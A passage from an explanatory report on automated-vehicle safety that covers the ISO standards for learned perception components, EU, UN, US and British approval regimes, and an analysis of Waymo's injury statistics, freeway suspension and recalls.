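Suppose six of taxi A's eight deaths happened because its detector misses wheelchair users in low sun. The company knows about this fault and has a software update that would fix it, but has put off the update until next year. Few people would call this risk reasonable, yet taxi A passes both numerical tests. It would also satisfy the EU definition, which is based only on the overall level of risk.

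Taxi B exceeds the fixed limit. But if its engineers know of no practicable improvement, and human drivers would otherwise make the same trips, keeping it off the road would lead to more deaths. An assessor could defend approving it, and the EU footnote does not rule this out. The campus shuttle causes deaths no more often than taxi A, but it doubles the risk on a quiet site where human drivers were driving safely, so its risk is unreasonable under the EU definition.

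Matching human drivers may also fall short of what the public will accept. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3 per cent wanted less strict ones.

Counting deaths before launch could not distinguish these three vehicles, because supporting even the fixed limit requires 30 million hours without a death. Developers therefore have to base their safety arguments on the causes of possible collisions, and three ISO documents each cover a different set of those causes.

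### A missed pedestrian under three standards

A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h towards the setting sun when a pedestrian steps into the road, and its neural network does not detect them.

One possible cause is a damaged memory cell that has altered some of the network's weights. This is a malfunction, so ISO 26262 applies. Engineers rate the hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. Together, these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. A collision at this speed can kill, pedestrians are common in cities, and the car has no driver to step in, so the hazard gets level D, the strictest. At that level, ISO 26262 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that lead to the hazard. A suitable safeguard is for the car to compute a checksum from the weights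 and compare it with a stored value.

If the same network only assisted a driver, engineers could claim a lower level because the driver might brake, but that claim depends on the driver paying attention. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on two fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the board blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation.

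Even if the memory is sound and the camera meets its specification, low sun behind the pedestrian can wash out their outline. Nothing has malfunctioned, so an engineer working only from ISO 26262 would find nothing to repair. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this case. In its terms, the low sun is a triggering condition and the system's weakness in that light is a functional insufficiency.

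Engineers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by changing the design, for example by adding radar or making the car slow down when it faces the sun. They look for unknown hazards through long test drives and varied simulations. The standard requires them to set a criterion for the remaining risk but lets them choose the figure. The EU regulation also separates malfunctions, which it covers under "functional safety", from hazards such as missed detections, fog and sunlight, which it covers under "operational safety".

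Neither standard was written for a component whose behaviour comes from data. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, addresses the reason this network fails in low sun, which may be that only 200 of its million training images showed a pedestrian against the sun. Engineers trace how that gap in the data leads to a wrong output and then to a hazard at the level of the car. The document describes itself as an extension of both older standards, so it covers the corrupted weights as well as the missing images.

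It also covers some components that ISO 21448 does not. A learned engine controller works without sensing the car's surroundings, so ISO 21448 excludes it, but a fault in the controller could still make the car surge forward.

The division between the documents is less clear in practice. Suppose a network misses pedestrians against the sun because the people who labelled its training images could hardly see them and left them unlabelled. An assessor could call this a systematic error in the development process or a functional insufficiency of the network. The repair is the same either way, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers both, which is a good reason to have a single document for the learned component.

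### Requirements, data and argument in ISO/PAS 8800

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 starts with safety requirements for the vehicle, from which developers derive requirements for the learned component. They then choose the type of model and the architecture around it, build the data sets, train and test the model, analyse its possible errors, and plan how to monitor it in service. They repeat these steps because they often need to revisit the data after a test.

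Engineers should find the low-sun problem when they derive the requirements. The assurance case for the emergency brake allowed a late detection in one encounter in 10,000. Suppose low sun occurs in 1 per cent of encounters and the engineers reserve half of the allowance for it. The network may then be late in up to 1 in 200 low-sun encounters (0.00005/0.01) and about 1 in 20,000 others. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need 600 low-sun encounters and about 60,000 others, all without a late detection.

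Developers must also choose which safety-related properties the model needs. ISO draws these from its general AI vocabulary, which includes robustness, reliability, controllability and explainability. For the pedestrian detector, robustness might mean that it still detects pedestrians in moderate glare. Testing a property requires a measure and a threshold, and ISO/PAS 8800 has guidance on designing both.

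The document sets out a separate life cycle for data. Developers analyse how faults in a data set could lead to harm, write requirements for the data, design the set, collect and label it, verify it, validate it, and maintain it. Verification would check that the test set contains 600 separate low-sun encounters, not 600 frames from a few drives. Validation would check whether those encounters resemble the low sun that the cars will meet. A set recorded entirely in Arizona could pass verification but fail validation for a fleet in Norway, where the sun stays low for hours and the road is often wet.

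All of this goes into an assurance argument, which combines numerical targets with qualitative reasons for trusting them. The numbers here would be the late-detection rates. The reasons would include why the low-sun recordings are representative and why dividing conditions into low sun and everything else misses no other dangerous condition. The developers have to re-evaluate the argument during operation, using field data. If the cars encounter low sun more often than the developers assumed, the company may have to restrict the cars' use or retrain the network. ISO/PAS 8800 treats retraining as the start of a new round of validation and approval.

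ISO considers it impossible for ISO/PAS 8800 to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. A manufacturer that follows it fully may therefore still have to persuade someone that a given failure rate, such as one late detection in 200 low-sun encounters, is acceptable.

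ISO marked the document "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publication. The form of the revision is unsettled, since ISO has abandoned two preliminary projects that would have split the document into parts. On 16 March it dropped the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have covered general requirements. Work on a separate technical report began on 2 June. The register of DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Worked examples would help developers, but a technical report sets no requirements.

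### European type approval

None of these documents authorises anyone to put a car on the road. In the European Union, an approval authority has to examine a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. For automated driving, the 2022 regulation combines five kinds of assessment:

- the traffic scenarios the vehicle must handle
- the safety concept and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management
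- physical tests of the most relevant scenarios
- the credibility of the manufacturer's simulations
- the manufacturer's system for reporting on safety in service

The rules on pedestrians are unusually specific. At up to 60 km/h in town or country, the vehicle must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. For someone who steps into its lane, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

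v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the time taken to start emergency braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h the result is 1.41 seconds, or 19.5 metres. A driverless car in the position of the emergency brake described at the start, with a pedestrian stepping out 25 metres ahead, would therefore have to stop in time. A tenth of a second is only three camera images, but the rule applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The regulation makes no exception for low sun, because the vehicle must meet the requirement whatever the environmental conditions.

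A few track tests give little evidence of how often a vehicle breaks such a rule. The shuttle that hits a pedestrian in one encounter in 170 would have an 89 per cent chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests, and it would almost certainly pass if tested in ordinary daylight. The regulation therefore uses the tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. The authority spot-checks whether the documents are true and whether the manufacturer follows its own processes. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

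EU approval covers particular uses: vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. According to the recitals on Europalov, a register of EU legislation, the amendment brings several definitions closer to the United Nations rules. It also removes the limit on the number of valet-parking vehicles a manufacturer can have approved, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains. Valet parking at walking pace is a sensible first use because a car moving at 6 km/h stops in well under a metre once its brakes take hold.

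### The United Nations rules and their status

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement, is a template that each country may turn into national law. The EU, Japan and South Korea use the UN Regulation, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

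The UN Regulation was still not in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect about a month later, but the formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) gives a much longer timetable. The UN sent the draft, numbered 185, to member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. That points to the end of January 2027, in line with the date the working party's secretary gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The draft looks unlikely to be blocked, because more than half the countries took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour.

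Both forms apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that hand control back to a driver at the limits of that domain. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and a way to monitor the vehicles in service. The vehicle must record safety-related data. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules contain general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones. The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters chose this deliberately and relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

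The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. But a proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a "general concept" and does not recommend a particular way of applying it. One manufacturer could compare crash rates with those of selected drivers, while another could simulate how an attentive driver would react in each scenario, and the two methods might well give different results for the same car. Consumer Reports objects that the benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria. This seems right, although choosing a single criterion too early could reward cars that do well only on that measure. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global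 Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance was due before the UN working party in September 2026.

### Self-certification in the United States and authorisation in Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and do not need approval for a design before selling it. The standards mostly cover equipment, and in mid-2026 they had no rules specifically for automated driving. In June, NHTSA proposed letting vehicles without a driver omit the brake pedal while keeping the same stopping distances. It said that whether the brakes come on "appropriately given a specific driving scenario" is a separate question about the automated system, and this is the question raised by the missed pedestrian.

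NHTSA relies instead on oversight after deployment. Companies have to report certain crashes, and the agency can investigate and press for a recall. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride after crashes in Texas in which the company's cars changed lanes badly or failed to respond to other vehicles and stationary objects. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well, because a crash rate can't be calculated without them.

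A vehicle that does not meet the equipment standards needs an exemption before its owner can charge for rides. To grant one, NHTSA must generally conclude that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Zoox, whose cars have no manual controls, applied in September 2025 and was still waiting for a decision in mid-2026. On 26 June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, noting that few companies would have joined and that safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak.

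The UN rules do not apply in the United States, although the American delegation supported them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a domestic process and to give notice if it cannot adopt the rules. Covington expects any American rulemaking to be long and uncertain. Consumer Reports warns that if NHTSA adopts the safety case without independent review, manufacturers alone will decide whether their cars are safe enough.

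In Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation in addition to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and names a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Services without a responsible person on board also need a licensed operator. The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to permit small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

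| Regime | Decision before deployment | Benchmark | Main check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval of the automated driving system | No more risk than manual driving | Reports to the approval authority |
| UN Regulation, once in force | Type approval, recognised by other countries | Competent and careful driver | Monitoring and reports to authorities |
| United States | Manufacturer certifies to equipment standards | No unreasonable risk to safety | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
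| Britain, once fully in force | Type approval and authorisation as self-driving | Careful and competent drivers | Fines, suspension and incident inspectors |

The American system let companies deploy early, which helps in assessing reliability because one company's vehicles have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026. In the company's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November).

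Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They count every crash in which someone reports an injury, whoever was at fault, and divide by the distance driven. They calculate the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own.

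Chance can hardly explain a difference this large. If, for illustration, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles after that correction, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Allowing for random variation in the 194, the reduction would be between 79 and 84 per cent.

Errors in the human benchmark could matter more. Without any correction for unreported crashes, the human total falls to about 734 and the reduction to 74 per cent. The result also depends on which human drivers are included. If reckless or impaired drivers caused half of the human crashes in a tenth of the mileage, the remaining drivers would have 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 68 per cent below theirs. Comparing Waymo with these remaining drivers is closer to what the UN and British rules call for. Waymo's cars are also newer and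 better maintained than many of the cars around them.

Even after these corrections, there is strong evidence that the service has injured fewer people than ordinary driving would have. This evidence also partly addresses Koopman's objection that each software update makes earlier mileage less relevant. A single version that drove 20 million miles would have about 14 injury crashes at Waymo's rate, compared with 80 at the human rate in the example, so a bad update would soon be visible in the injury figures.

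### Why the record does not settle the question of deaths

Deaths are too rare for this. At the death rate RAND uses for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, and even covering that distance without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

Waymo's record is not free of deaths if it includes every crash regardless of fault, as the injury comparison does. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Excluding such crashes from Waymo's record because its car was not to blame, while keeping them in the human record, would bias the comparison. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. If Waymo's true death rate were also 82 per cent below the human rate, a fleet would have about a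 90 per cent chance of passing the test by having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles.

The death rate cannot be inferred from the injury result, because automated cars may have a different ratio of injuries to deaths than human-driven cars. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark for a service that drives mostly in cities. At 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles takes 10.8 million hours, which is little more than a third of the driving time without a death needed to show that the cars meet the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

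### The freeway suspension and the recalls

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. According to Fortune, the company said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, and a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

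These incidents are not included in a count of injury crashes, although a car among road workers at freeway speed could easily kill someone. There is also less data on this part of the operational design domain. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were driven on other roads and provide little evidence about freeway closures.

Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect of a systematic failure, because they all run the same software. This is a good reason to stop a whole fleet after a few harmless incidents, and it explains why a company might pause rides in states where nothing has gone wrong.

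Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. Recalls are consistent with the injury figures because a fleet, like taxi A, can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a particular fault that makes part of its risk unreasonable.
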